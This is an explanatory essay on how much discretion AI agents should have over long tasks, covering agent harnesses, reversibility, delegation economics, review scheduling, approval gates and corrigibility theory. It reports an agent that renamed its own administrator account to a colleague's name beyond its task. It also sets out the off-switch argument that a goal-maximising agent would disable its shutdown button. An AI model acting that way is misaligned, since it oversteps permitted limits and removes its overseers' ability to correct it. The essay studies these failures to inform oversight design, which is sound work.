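# How Much Discretion AI Agents Should Have as Their Tasks Get Longer

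## What discretion, task length and reversibility mean

An AI agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that uses tools to take actions toward a goal over many steps. It may search the web, edit files, run programs, send messages or place orders, and it continues until it produces a final answer or something stops it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents now work for hours or days between human instructions, so a principal who hands over a long task has to decide beforehand which choices the agent may make without asking. Those choices make up the agent's discretion. How much discretion the agent should have depends on its competence and on the stakes, as with a human employee. It also depends on the length of the task and on whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, both of which are harder to define than they seem.

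### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop of three steps, in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. The model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tools and enforces its permissions.

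*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. By then the model may have made hundreds of tool calls, and the loop doesn't require a person to look at any of them.

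The prompt carries the history of the run, so it keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text (counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call. Codex stays under the limit by context compaction, in which the harness replaces the prompt with a shorter stand-in for what has happened so far once it passes a set size. A long run therefore proceeds on a summary of its own past, and every summary has to include any restriction the user set at the start, unless the harness supplies it again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes another remedy, clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a structured handover note. Its engineers had found that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and that some begin wrapping up early when they seem to be near the limit.

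### A run in a simulated company

A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent stops, and its trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations. One trajectory illustrates most of the distinctions that matter here. It comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test environment built to resemble a small software firm, with a chat system, shared files and simulated colleagues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the released log.

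The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up in the directory, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. (Xu and colleagues report a similar shortcut in their own paper, though there the agent renames another user.)

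The agent made ordinary mistakes. It sent a message to the wrong person, proceeded as if it had reached the right one, and never checked, although two of its observations contained evidence of the error. The models of that period were much weaker than today's, and the run doesn't show how often current agents make such mistakes, but it does show how such a failure can develop step by step.

### Capability, permission and discretion

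Capability is what an agent can do, permission is what the system lets it do, and discretion is what it may decide without asking. The agent that renamed an account was capable of doing so, and it had permission because the administrator login carried that power. It lacked discretion, because Wang and colleagues judged that the task did not authorise changes to the user directory, although nothing in the software marked that boundary.

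An agent's capability is separate from its discretion, though people conflate the two when they talk about how "autonomous" it is. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that organisations routinely make this distinction with human staff: an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. A weak system can also have wide discretion if its possible actions are limited enough. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day unsupervised. They treat autonomy as the designer's decision, not a result of the agent's capability.

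Codex is a working example of this separation. OpenAI's documentation describes two layers of control, a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically access, which by default includes the current working folder but not the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. The agent can usually keep working inside the sandbox, but a step outside it triggers a request to the user. OpenAI notes that the user can approve that action once or approve all actions of that type. A user who approves the whole type gives the agent more discretion mid-run, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

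Both layers have gaps. Bolin says that the sandbox covers only commands run through Codex's own command-line tool, and that outside tools that users connect have to enforce their own limits. Written instructions are even weaker. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that is technically able to send a valid order to a stockbroker but has no authority to place one. A prompt that assigns it the role of researcher may steer its behaviour, but the agent can still overstep that role, so something outside the model has to refuse the order if the limit is to hold regardless of what the model produces.

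### Four ways for a task to be long

"Long", like "autonomous", can mean several things. One measure of a task's length is human working time, the hours a skilled person would need to complete it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Human working time indicates how demanding a task is, not how long an agent will spend on it.

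The second measure is clock time, and the third is the number of steps or tokens. These two can diverge considerably. Wang and colleagues contrast RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks whose time budgets run up to eight hours, with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which each decision is simple but runs exceed 20 million tokens. The fourth measure is the number of changes made outside the agent's own workspace, such as messages sent, records altered and money moved.

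The renamed-account run lasted 22 minutes by the second measure and was fairly long by the third, at 98 agent actions. It was tiny by the fourth, because it contained only two external changes, the new name on the account and the message to the wrong colleague. Those two changes were what mattered. More than four fifths of the trajectory was waiting, so the run's length in steps mostly reflected its harmless part.

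Counting steps after a run can also overstate how long a task is. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. An agent can complete a long task with a small context window if it summarises as it goes, while one with a very large window may retain nothing between sessions.

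The length that matters for deciding how much discretion to give an agent is its operating horizon, which is how long it works on a task without human input. It too can be measured in minutes, steps or external changes. Steps matter because each one is another opportunity for error, and external changes matter because they let an error affect other people, not just the agent's own files.

### What it takes to undo an action

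Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo the effects of an action. It comes in degrees, a view that *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces through earlier machine learning research. Four everyday cases show the range.

Editing a private draft is close to the fully reversible end. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed version or acted on it. A private draft with a version history meets all three. Deleting a file that has a backup may meet them too, if the backup is complete and accessible. But if a colleague has since created a new version of the file, restoring the old one over it destroys the colleague's work.

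Sending an email to an outsider immediately fails the third condition. The agent can delete its stored copy and send a correction, but the recipient still knows what the first message contained. A refund is a new action that offsets a payment without erasing it, which engineers call compensation. It may incur fees, take time or depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the money.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) calculate the cost of undoing an action in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*. Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1 unit, except returning an item, which costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, the item may sell out first, but in either case one further action restores the earlier situation, so undoing the attempt always costs 1. To undo an order before shipping and get back to a full cart, the agent cancels,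 searches again and adds the item again, for a total of 3. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12. That is the best case, because the item may sell out again before the agent can put it back in the cart, and no fixed number of attempts is sure to be enough, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

Canonaco and colleagues therefore define two kinds of reversibility. An action is *weakly* reversible within a budget *k* if, from each of its possible outcomes, at least one possible route back stays within *k*. It is *strongly* reversible within *k* if the agent has a recovery plan that stays within *k* even in the worst case. Only strong reversibility caps the loss, and they suggest that an action that isn't strongly reversible within an acceptable budget may call for human approval. The difference is easy to miss in practice because "you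 can always cancel" usually means weak reversibility.

A better model does not remove the losses involved in undoing some actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that need compensation and those that cannot be undone at all. It shows that if a share ρ of a task's actions can be undone without unavoidable loss, a run of *n* actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* that cannot. With ρ at 95%, that is about one action in a run of 20 and about twenty in a run of 400. The remedy is to give the tools more ways to cancel actions, or to rearrange the work so that the irreversible steps come last.

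Whether an action can be reversed is separate from how much harm it does. An email with a typing error is irreversible but trivial, while a payment refunded after a month may have caused serious trouble in the meantime. A reversible action also stays in effect until somebody notices it. In the simulated company, someone could have restored the account's name in moments from the same administration page, but nobody did, because the agent had not registered that anything was wrong and no one else was watching.

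### The controls, and the question

A principal can limit an agent's discretion in several ways. An approval gate holds an action until a human or an automated reviewer allows it. A review point is a scheduled time for a human to look at the work so far, whatever the agent is doing. A checkpoint is a saved state of the agent or its environment, and a rollback restores that state after something has gone wrong. A rollback recovers only what the checkpoint saved, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, restoring the agent's own state would have left the account under its new name.

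All of these controls work from outside the model. Corrigibility is the agent's own disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its principal, and it matters most when the external controls are weak. Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal or limits it was given, is one reason to want both corrigibility and external controls.

Where to place the controls depends partly on when failures happen. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If λₜ is the hazard at step *t*, the chance of getting through *N* steps without failure is (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N). With a constant hazard of 1% per step, this is 0.99 to the power *N*, which falls below one half at step 69. Wang and colleagues offer this constant-rate figure only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error, and one error may make the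 next more likely. A rising hazard, unlike a constant one, would be a reason to supervise the agent more closely later in the run.

Longer tasks give reasons both for and against allowing an agent more discretion. Requiring approval for every action in the renamed-account run would have interrupted someone 98 times in 22 minutes, about once every thirteen seconds, and few people would read the ninetieth request with care. OpenAI cites reducing this approval fatigue as a reason for letting Codex work freely inside its sandbox. But a longer run also gives an early mistake more time to spread. In the sequence Wang and colleagues describe, an agent picks up a false assumption from something it has read and keeps it in memory. Another agent then reuses the assumption, and an action based on it eventually changes an outside system in a way that no checkpoint can reverse.

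Reversibility looks like a way to ease the conflict. Requiring approval only for external changes would have paused the renamed-account run twice instead of 98 times, and the first pause would have shown a reviewer that the agent was about to take a colleague's name. However, this is only one run, and it happens to suit the argument. The approach works only if the harness can identify external actions and which of them can be undone, and if the reviewer pays attention to each request.

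The evidence on these points varies widely in kind. Formal theory derives how much freedom to grant and how often to check, under assumptions that real agents may not meet. Benchmarks measure success as tasks lengthen, mostly in settings where a failure harms nobody. Step-by-step studies and controlled experiments examine how errors build up, whether agents keep to their instructions, and whether human reviewers catch what they should. Engineering tests try checkpoints and rollback on working software. Usage records show how much freedom people grant in practice, which may not be how much they should grant. Case reports describe particular long runs in detail but don't show how typical they are. Developers and public bodies have also written rules for setting autonomy, often before there was evidence to support them.

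## Theory of delegation: how much freedom to give and how often to check

Economists began studying discretion decades before AI agents existed. In their standard model, a principal delegates a decision to someone who is better informed but has slightly different aims, and must set the limits before knowing what the situation will require. Engineers have studied the related problem of how often to save or inspect work on a machine that fails at random. Both problems have exact solutions under assumptions that no AI agent fully meets, but the solutions still show which quantities matter and roughly how much.

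### A cap on the agent's choices

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in his dissertation in the late 1970s and in *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. Anesi and Seidmann restate his main example in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2011). In this example, the right decision depends on a fact about the world, the state θ, which the agent observes and the principal does not. The principal knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the decision to equal θ, while the agent wants θ + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wants. The principal cannot use payments to influence the agent and can only restrict the agent's choices.

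Suppose an agent decides how much computing time to buy for a job. The job may need anything from nothing to $1,000 worth, and the agent tends to buy $200 more than the job needs, so *b* is 0.2 in thousands of dollars. The bias has the same effect whether it comes from a motive or from a systematic habit left over from training.

If the principal keeps control, the best guess without knowing θ is $500, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent has full freedom, the decision is always off by exactly *b*, so the loss is *b*², here 0.040. Full freedom gives the smaller loss here because the agent's bias does less harm than the principal's lack of information.

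A cap does better than either. Under a cap *k*, the agent buys θ + *b* if that is below *k*, and *k* otherwise. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the best cap must be the amount the principal would choose knowing only that the cap binds. The cap binds when θ exceeds *k* − *b*, and the average θ in that range is (*k* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *k* gives *k* = 1 − *b*, or $800 in the example. The agent is then off by *b* whenever θ is below 1 − 2*b*. Above that point, its error ranges evenly from +*b* to −*b*, with an average square of *b*²/3. The total loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is about 0.029 for *b* = 0.2.

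Full freedom is better than keeping control only when *b* is below about 0.29, but capped freedom is better than keeping control whenever *b* is below 0.5. At *b* = 0.3, the loss is 0.083 from keeping control, 0.090 from full freedom and 0.054 from the best cap. An agent that is too biased for full freedom can therefore still be worth using within a limit, though the limit tightens as the bias grows. The reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) describes this link between discretion and aligned preferences as one of Holmström's main results.

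The exact form of the limit is less robust. Permissions for software agents tend to come in a few discrete kinds, such as read, draft and send. Anesi and Seidmann find that when there are only a few possible states, the principal may do best to forbid some middle options as well as the high ones. Their example is a judge who tells jurors not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise when the evidence supports either the serious charge or none. In their model, a slightly larger bias usually doesn't shrink the permitted set.

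### Who decides when the principal only signs

Holmström's cap works without further involvement from the principal. Many principals prefer to keep the final say on each decision, and *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why that may give them less control than they expect. It distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

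In their model, the principal learns what the available projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. The principal picks her own favourite if she knows what the projects are worth, and otherwise approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing without that knowledge could be worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the principal understands four requests in five and the agent is informed 90% of the time, the agent effectively decides 18% of cases. If the principal understands only one request in ten, the figure rises to 81%, even though she still has the same right to refuse.

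Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority downwards. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have time only to approve it. A reviewer who gets a request at step 300 of an agent's run is in a similar position, because the reasons for the request lie in the previous 299 steps. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that advise managers. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if the managers still sign off on every decision.

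Giving up formal authority has a benefit in this theory, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to gather information. Ball and Gao show that when information is costly to acquire, a principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. These arguments apply poorly to AI because they depend on the agent weighing its own effort against its own reward, whereas a language model's thoroughness depends mostly on its training, instructions and computing budget.

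### What a longer task changes

A principal writing instructions can foresee most of the choices in an hour's work, but doing so for a week's work is much harder. This greater uncertainty is a reason to grant more freedom. Laussel and Long (2019), who model voters setting limits on a politician, call this the state-uncertainty principle: the best range of discretion widens as uncertainty about the state of the world increases.

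If θ in Holmström's example ranges from 0 to *W* instead of from 0 to 1, the expected loss from keeping control becomes *W*²/12, while the expected loss from full freedom is still *b*². With *b* at 0.2, doubling *W* from 1 to 2 raises the loss from keeping control to 0.333 and leaves the loss from full freedom at 0.040.

But the bias may grow too, if the agent drifts from its instructions over a long run. With *W* back at 1 and *b* doubled to 0.4, the expected loss is 0.075 under the best cap and 0.083 if the principal keeps control, so delegation barely helps. If *W* and *b* both double, every loss is four times its original value, but the best cap is again at 80% of the range, because its share of the range depends only on the ratio of *b* to *W*. A longer task therefore justifies a larger share of discretion if the principal's ignorance grows faster than the agent's bias, and a smaller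 share if it grows more slowly.

All of this assumes the principal knows *b*. A principal who believes the bias is 0.1 when it is 0.4 will set the cap at 0.9 and lose 0.102 on average, which is worse than not delegating. Such mistakes are plausible with AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can delegate a choice to a generative AI. Delegating causes losses in two ways, through the AI's bias relative to people in general and through its failure to tailor the choice to that person. The model also allows for people who assume the AI shares human preferences, or their own.

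*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) offers a partial remedy for a principal who does not know the agent's bias. It shows that if large errors hurt the principal disproportionately enough, a single cap for every agent is best, and the principal gains nothing by offering different terms to different types of agent. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a principal who does not know how likely the various states are and tries to limit the worst case. Among fixed rules, the best choice for this principal is full freedom if *b* is at most 1/2 and none if it is higher. At *b* = 0.4 this principal leaves the agent free, whereas Holmström's would cap it at 0.6, only because Holmström's principal knows how likely each state is.

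Randomising the limits improves on any fixed rule. The best scheme found by He and colleagues always allows one default action, always forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range of actions, with randomly chosen limits. For *b* = 0.5 it reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.167, but for *b* = 0.2 only from 0.040 to 0.039, so it is hardly worthwhile for a well-aligned agent. The scheme remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is more useful in practice because testing can more easily establish how large a bias gets than what it will be on a given day.

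### How often to review

A cap limits what the agent may do, but the principal also has to decide how long to leave it alone. Suppose a review takes time *C*, errors arrive at a constant hazard rate *h* per hour, and each error stays hidden until the next review. An error is equally likely to occur at any moment in an interval of length *T*, so on average it spoils the work done in half the interval. Per hour of agent work, reviewing costs *C*/*T* and errors cost *hT*/2. Lengthening the interval lowers the cost of reviewing and raises the cost of errors. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *h*/2, is zero, which gives

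*T* = √(2*C*/*h*).

Young derived this formula in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) for computing jobs that might crash. A crash is immediately obvious and destroys the work done since the last saved state, whereas an agent's hidden error spoils the work that comes after it, but each wastes half an interval of work on average. For an IBM machine that ran for about 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its state, Young calculated that the best interval was 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have used his result for fifty years.

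If a review takes 15 minutes and the agent makes one error every 20 hours, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 0.25 × 20), or about 3.2 hours. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, with one error every 200 hours, the best interval is 10 hours, only about three times as long. Under these assumptions, people who increase an agent's freedom in proportion to its measured reliability will give it too much.

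At the best interval, the total overhead, which is review time plus lost work, is √(2*Ch*) per hour of agent work. In the example, it falls from about 16% to 5%. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) extends the formula to several levels of check, each with its own duration and its own kind of error, and shows that the overheads add up across levels. For an agent, the levels could be automatic tests every few minutes and a human review every few hours.

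The interval between reviews doesn't need to be precise. Making it twice or half the ideal length increases the total time lost by only 25%, and because the ideal interval depends on the square root of the hazard rate, an estimate of that rate would have to be off by a factor of four to cause an error that large. The relative value of people's time matters more. The formula adds hours of review to hours of agent work as if they were worth the same. If an hour of the reviewer's time is worth ten hours of the agent's, a 15-minute review counts as 150 minutes, and the best interval at one error per 20 hours rises from 3.2 hours to 10.

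So far we have assumed that a review takes the same time however much work there is to check. Suppose the reviewer also needs time *r* to read each hour of the agent's work. The total becomes *C*/*T* + *r* + *hT*/2. Since *r* doesn't depend on *T*, the best interval is unchanged, but *r* sets a minimum for human effort. If an hour of work takes six minutes to read, people spend at least 10% of the agent's running time on reading, even if the agent never fails. If the agent produces five times as much per hour, the minimum rises to 50%. Greater reliability doesn't lower this minimum unless someone decides to stop reading everything.

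The result changes again if the reviewer rereads the whole draft every time, because late reviews take more work than early ones. Luo and Ding (2026) prove in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that for a fixed number of reviews, the best schedule starts early and never shortens the gaps between reviews. The gaps are almost equal if reviewing takes very little work, but if the work grows steeply enough as the draft gets longer, the best schedule puts all the reviews at the very start.

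Luo and Ding tested this on ten-stage jobs with three reviews, using language models as writer, reviewer and judge. In ten web-page tasks, work reviewed after stages 1, 3 and 6 averaged 7.74 out of 10 for quality. Near-even spacing averaged 7.56, and three late reviews averaged 6.58, even though the late schedule gave the reviewer the most to read. Work with no review averaged 4.36. In a second test, on 40 sections of scientific papers, every schedule with reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, compared with 3.93 without reviews. The schedules in that test differed by about the size of the statistical error, so it is much stronger evidence for having reviews than for any particular timing.

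*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested when people should review an agent's work. The researchers first watched eight users deal with failed agent runs. Users who noticed a bad result typically searched the history from the beginning for the first wrong step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers' model counts all of that time and lets the chance of success vary by step. In an experiment with 48 participants, checks scheduled by the model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agents were simulations with fixed error rates, so the model had accurate inputs that a real principal would have to estimate.

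### When errors come in clusters

The square-root formula assumes that the hazard rate is constant and that errors are independent of one another. Benchmark data can test whether the hazard rate stays constant as tasks get longer. Independence was already doubtful in 1974, when Young noted that real computer failures come in bunches because people often think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. He still treated failures as random.

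Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined whether incidents cluster within AI agents' runs. Statistical models that used the record of earlier incidents in a run predicted later ones better than models that ignored it, both in logs from coding agents (78 test sessions containing 52 incidents) and in 950 runs of a benchmark with conflicting goals. The analysis was exploratory, and the incident labels for the coding logs were provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a run with two errors may simply have been a harder run. Either way, an error gives a principal reason to bring the next review forward, which a fixed timetable doesn't allow.

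Yan and colleagues then simulated a manager who can hand control back and forth between a person and an agent. The learned policy left the person in control 46.4% of the time in the base case, 0.9% when past errors raised the risk of new ones half as much, and 73.6% when they raised it 1.5 times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its base value had a comparable effect, cutting the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Yan and colleagues assumed that checking reduces later errors, so these percentages illustrate how sensitive the answer is and shouldn't guide anyone's staffing.

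### Why irreversible actions are different

The review formula assumes that an error only means redoing some work. If the agent also makes irreversible errors at a rate of *m* per hour, each with a loss of *L*, the total cost per hour becomes *C*/*T* + *hT*/2 + *mL*. The new term doesn't contain *T*, so the best interval doesn't change, and the principal bears the full loss however often the reviews take place. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong company, a reviewer who arrives ten minutes later can discover the error but not undo it, so irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

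Economists have a separate argument for caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined the development of natural land, and Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in investment decisions that year. An owner who leaves a wilderness intact can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it after building. As long as information about the wilderness's value is still to come, keeping the choice open has value of its own, and comparing only "build now" with "never build" leaves that value out.

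Suppose an agent clearing out storage finds an old database. Deleting it saves $1,000, but there is a 10% chance that it holds records another team needs, and losing those would cost $8,000. Deleting now has an expected gain of $1,000 − $800 = $200, so an agent that simply weighs costs and benefits deletes it. If the other team can answer within a week, waiting costs $50 in extra storage. The agent then deletes the database only if nobody needs it, and the expected gain is 0.9 × $1,000 − $50 = $850. Waiting is therefore worth $650 more than deleting now, even to a risk-neutral principal.

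The advantage disappears if the team never answers, or if a week's delay costs more than $700. It can also reverse when delay itself closes off an option, as when an offer expires or an intruder is copying files. The argument favours actions that leave more choices open, and those usually but not always involve waiting. It also explains why the irreversible steps of a long task belong at the end, when the agent and its principal have learned most of what they are going to learn. (The off-switch game, a model from the theory of corrigibility, applies related reasoning to whether an agent should let people shut it down.)

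### When to put a gate in front of an action

An approval gate costs money every time, so the principal needs a rule for where to place one. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *c* the cost of a review and *q* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action. Without a gate the expected loss is *pL*. With a gate it is *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*, the price of the review plus the loss from whatever slips through. The gate is worthwhile when

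*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a payment has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and an error would lose $100,000. A $20 review that catches 90% of errors prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.001 × $100,000 = $90, so the payment should wait for approval. At these rates, the review breaks even when the potential loss is about $22,000. Below that, the agent may as well proceed without review, even though the payment is irreversible. Any check on an irreversible action has to happen beforehand, but it is only worth doing if the potential loss is large enough.

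False alarms add to the cost. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of good payments and each blocked payment costs $5,000 in delay, each review costs another $100 and the gate does more harm than good. Even a gate that passes the test leaves an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*pL*, here $10 per payment. When *L* is large enough to ruin the principal, that remaining risk may be unacceptable, and it is then better to cap the agent's authority by withholding the permission.

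The rule treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a stream of actions to find what share should go unreviewed. If errors stay where they occur, it is best to review every action when the expected harm of an action is greater than the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, each increase in the unreviewed share adds more expected harm than the one before, and reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, where expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the optimum leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The rule would leave all of them unreviewed, because it doesn't count the damage that an unchecked error does to later steps.

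An agent's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The principal needs to know *p* for the particular action awaiting review.

The most fragile quantity is *q*, the share of errors a reviewer catches. In the payment example, a reviewer who catches only one error in five prevents $20 of expected loss, exactly what the review costs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading an agent's trace overlooked small but consequential errors, and experiments on human approval provide catch rates that can replace the assumed 90%. Aghion and Tirole's point about overload implies that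 *q* also depends on how many gates there are. If a flood of trivial requests lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.5, review prevents $40 less expected loss on every $100,000 payment. The cost of each trivial gate should include that loss, which is missed when gates are assessed one by one.

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may not spread its effort sensibly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a model of inspection on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written briefs against companies' financial statements after being told the error rate and the costs. In almost every review, Claude looked up either nothing or everything, switching near the point where the stated costs broke even, although partial checks would have been worthwhile. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed one. The paper also compared a cheaper model's drafts plus a review with the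 stronger model working alone. Neither arrangement let an error through, but drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

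## Theory of corrigibility: when an agent should defer to correction

A cap, an approval gate or a review works only if the agent complies with it. Models of delegation assume that it will. In Holmström's model, for example, the agent never exceeds its cap. The theory of corrigibility drops that assumption, because an agent that is good at pursuing a goal may have reason to avoid correction. Much of this theory concerns agents far more capable than today's, but it also bears on the everyday question of when an agent halfway through a long job should stop and let someone else decide.

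### Why a fixed goal conflicts with an off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent must repair it or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

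An agent that maximises a fixed goal has reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent values only finished reports. It expects to finish 100 if it keeps running, but sees a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes any. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to finish 80 reports on average. If disabling the switch takes as much effort as writing one report, it can expect to finish 99 by doing so. It would therefore disable the switch even though it places no value on its own survival.

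An obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high, possibly by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. They then examine a scheme that keeps the agent exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed, by giving it, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing.

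Making the agent indifferent to shutdown by compensating it also fails. An agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the scheme compensates it in full either way. The scheme also rewards the agent for arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so that simply watching is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever tails comes up, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for being shut down then rises to 10, and so does the value of the whole plan.

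### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what a human values but is unsure what that is. The agent can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain of 6 over acting at once is the expected harm that the overseer prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational overseer, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out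 good or bad.

If the perfect overseer is replaced by one who reads nothing and approves nine requests in ten at random, deferring is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, less than acting alone. If the overseer instead approves nine in ten unread but properly checks the tenth, deferring is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, more than acting alone. Both overseers approve at least nine requests in ten, so the agent can learn little from their approval rates about whether to defer to them.

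More generally, let *q* again be the share of bad actions the overseer catches, and *f* the share of good ones the overseer wrongly refuses. In this example, deferring is worth 2 + 6*q* − 8*f*, which beats acting alone when *q* is more than 4/3 of *f*. An overseer who catches half the bad actions and refuses a tenth of the good ones raises the value from 2 to 4.2. Mediocre oversight can therefore be well worth having, provided the overseer refuses bad actions sufficiently more often than good ones.

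The threshold also depends on how confident the agent is. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%, acting alone looks worth 9.6, and even a perfect overseer adds only 0.3. An overseer who catches every bad action but refuses one good action in twenty lowers the value to about 9.4, so the agent acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, where the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the passenger is a poor judge of its driving. But an overconfident agent reasons the same way about a competent adult.

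*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excess uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss grows as the agent has more options, so designers can't simply make it as doubtful as possible.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

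In the off-switch game the agent defers because it thinks the human knows something it doesn't. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an error in the agent's own model can remove that reason, just when people most need the switch. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which an agent infers what a human values from what the human does.)

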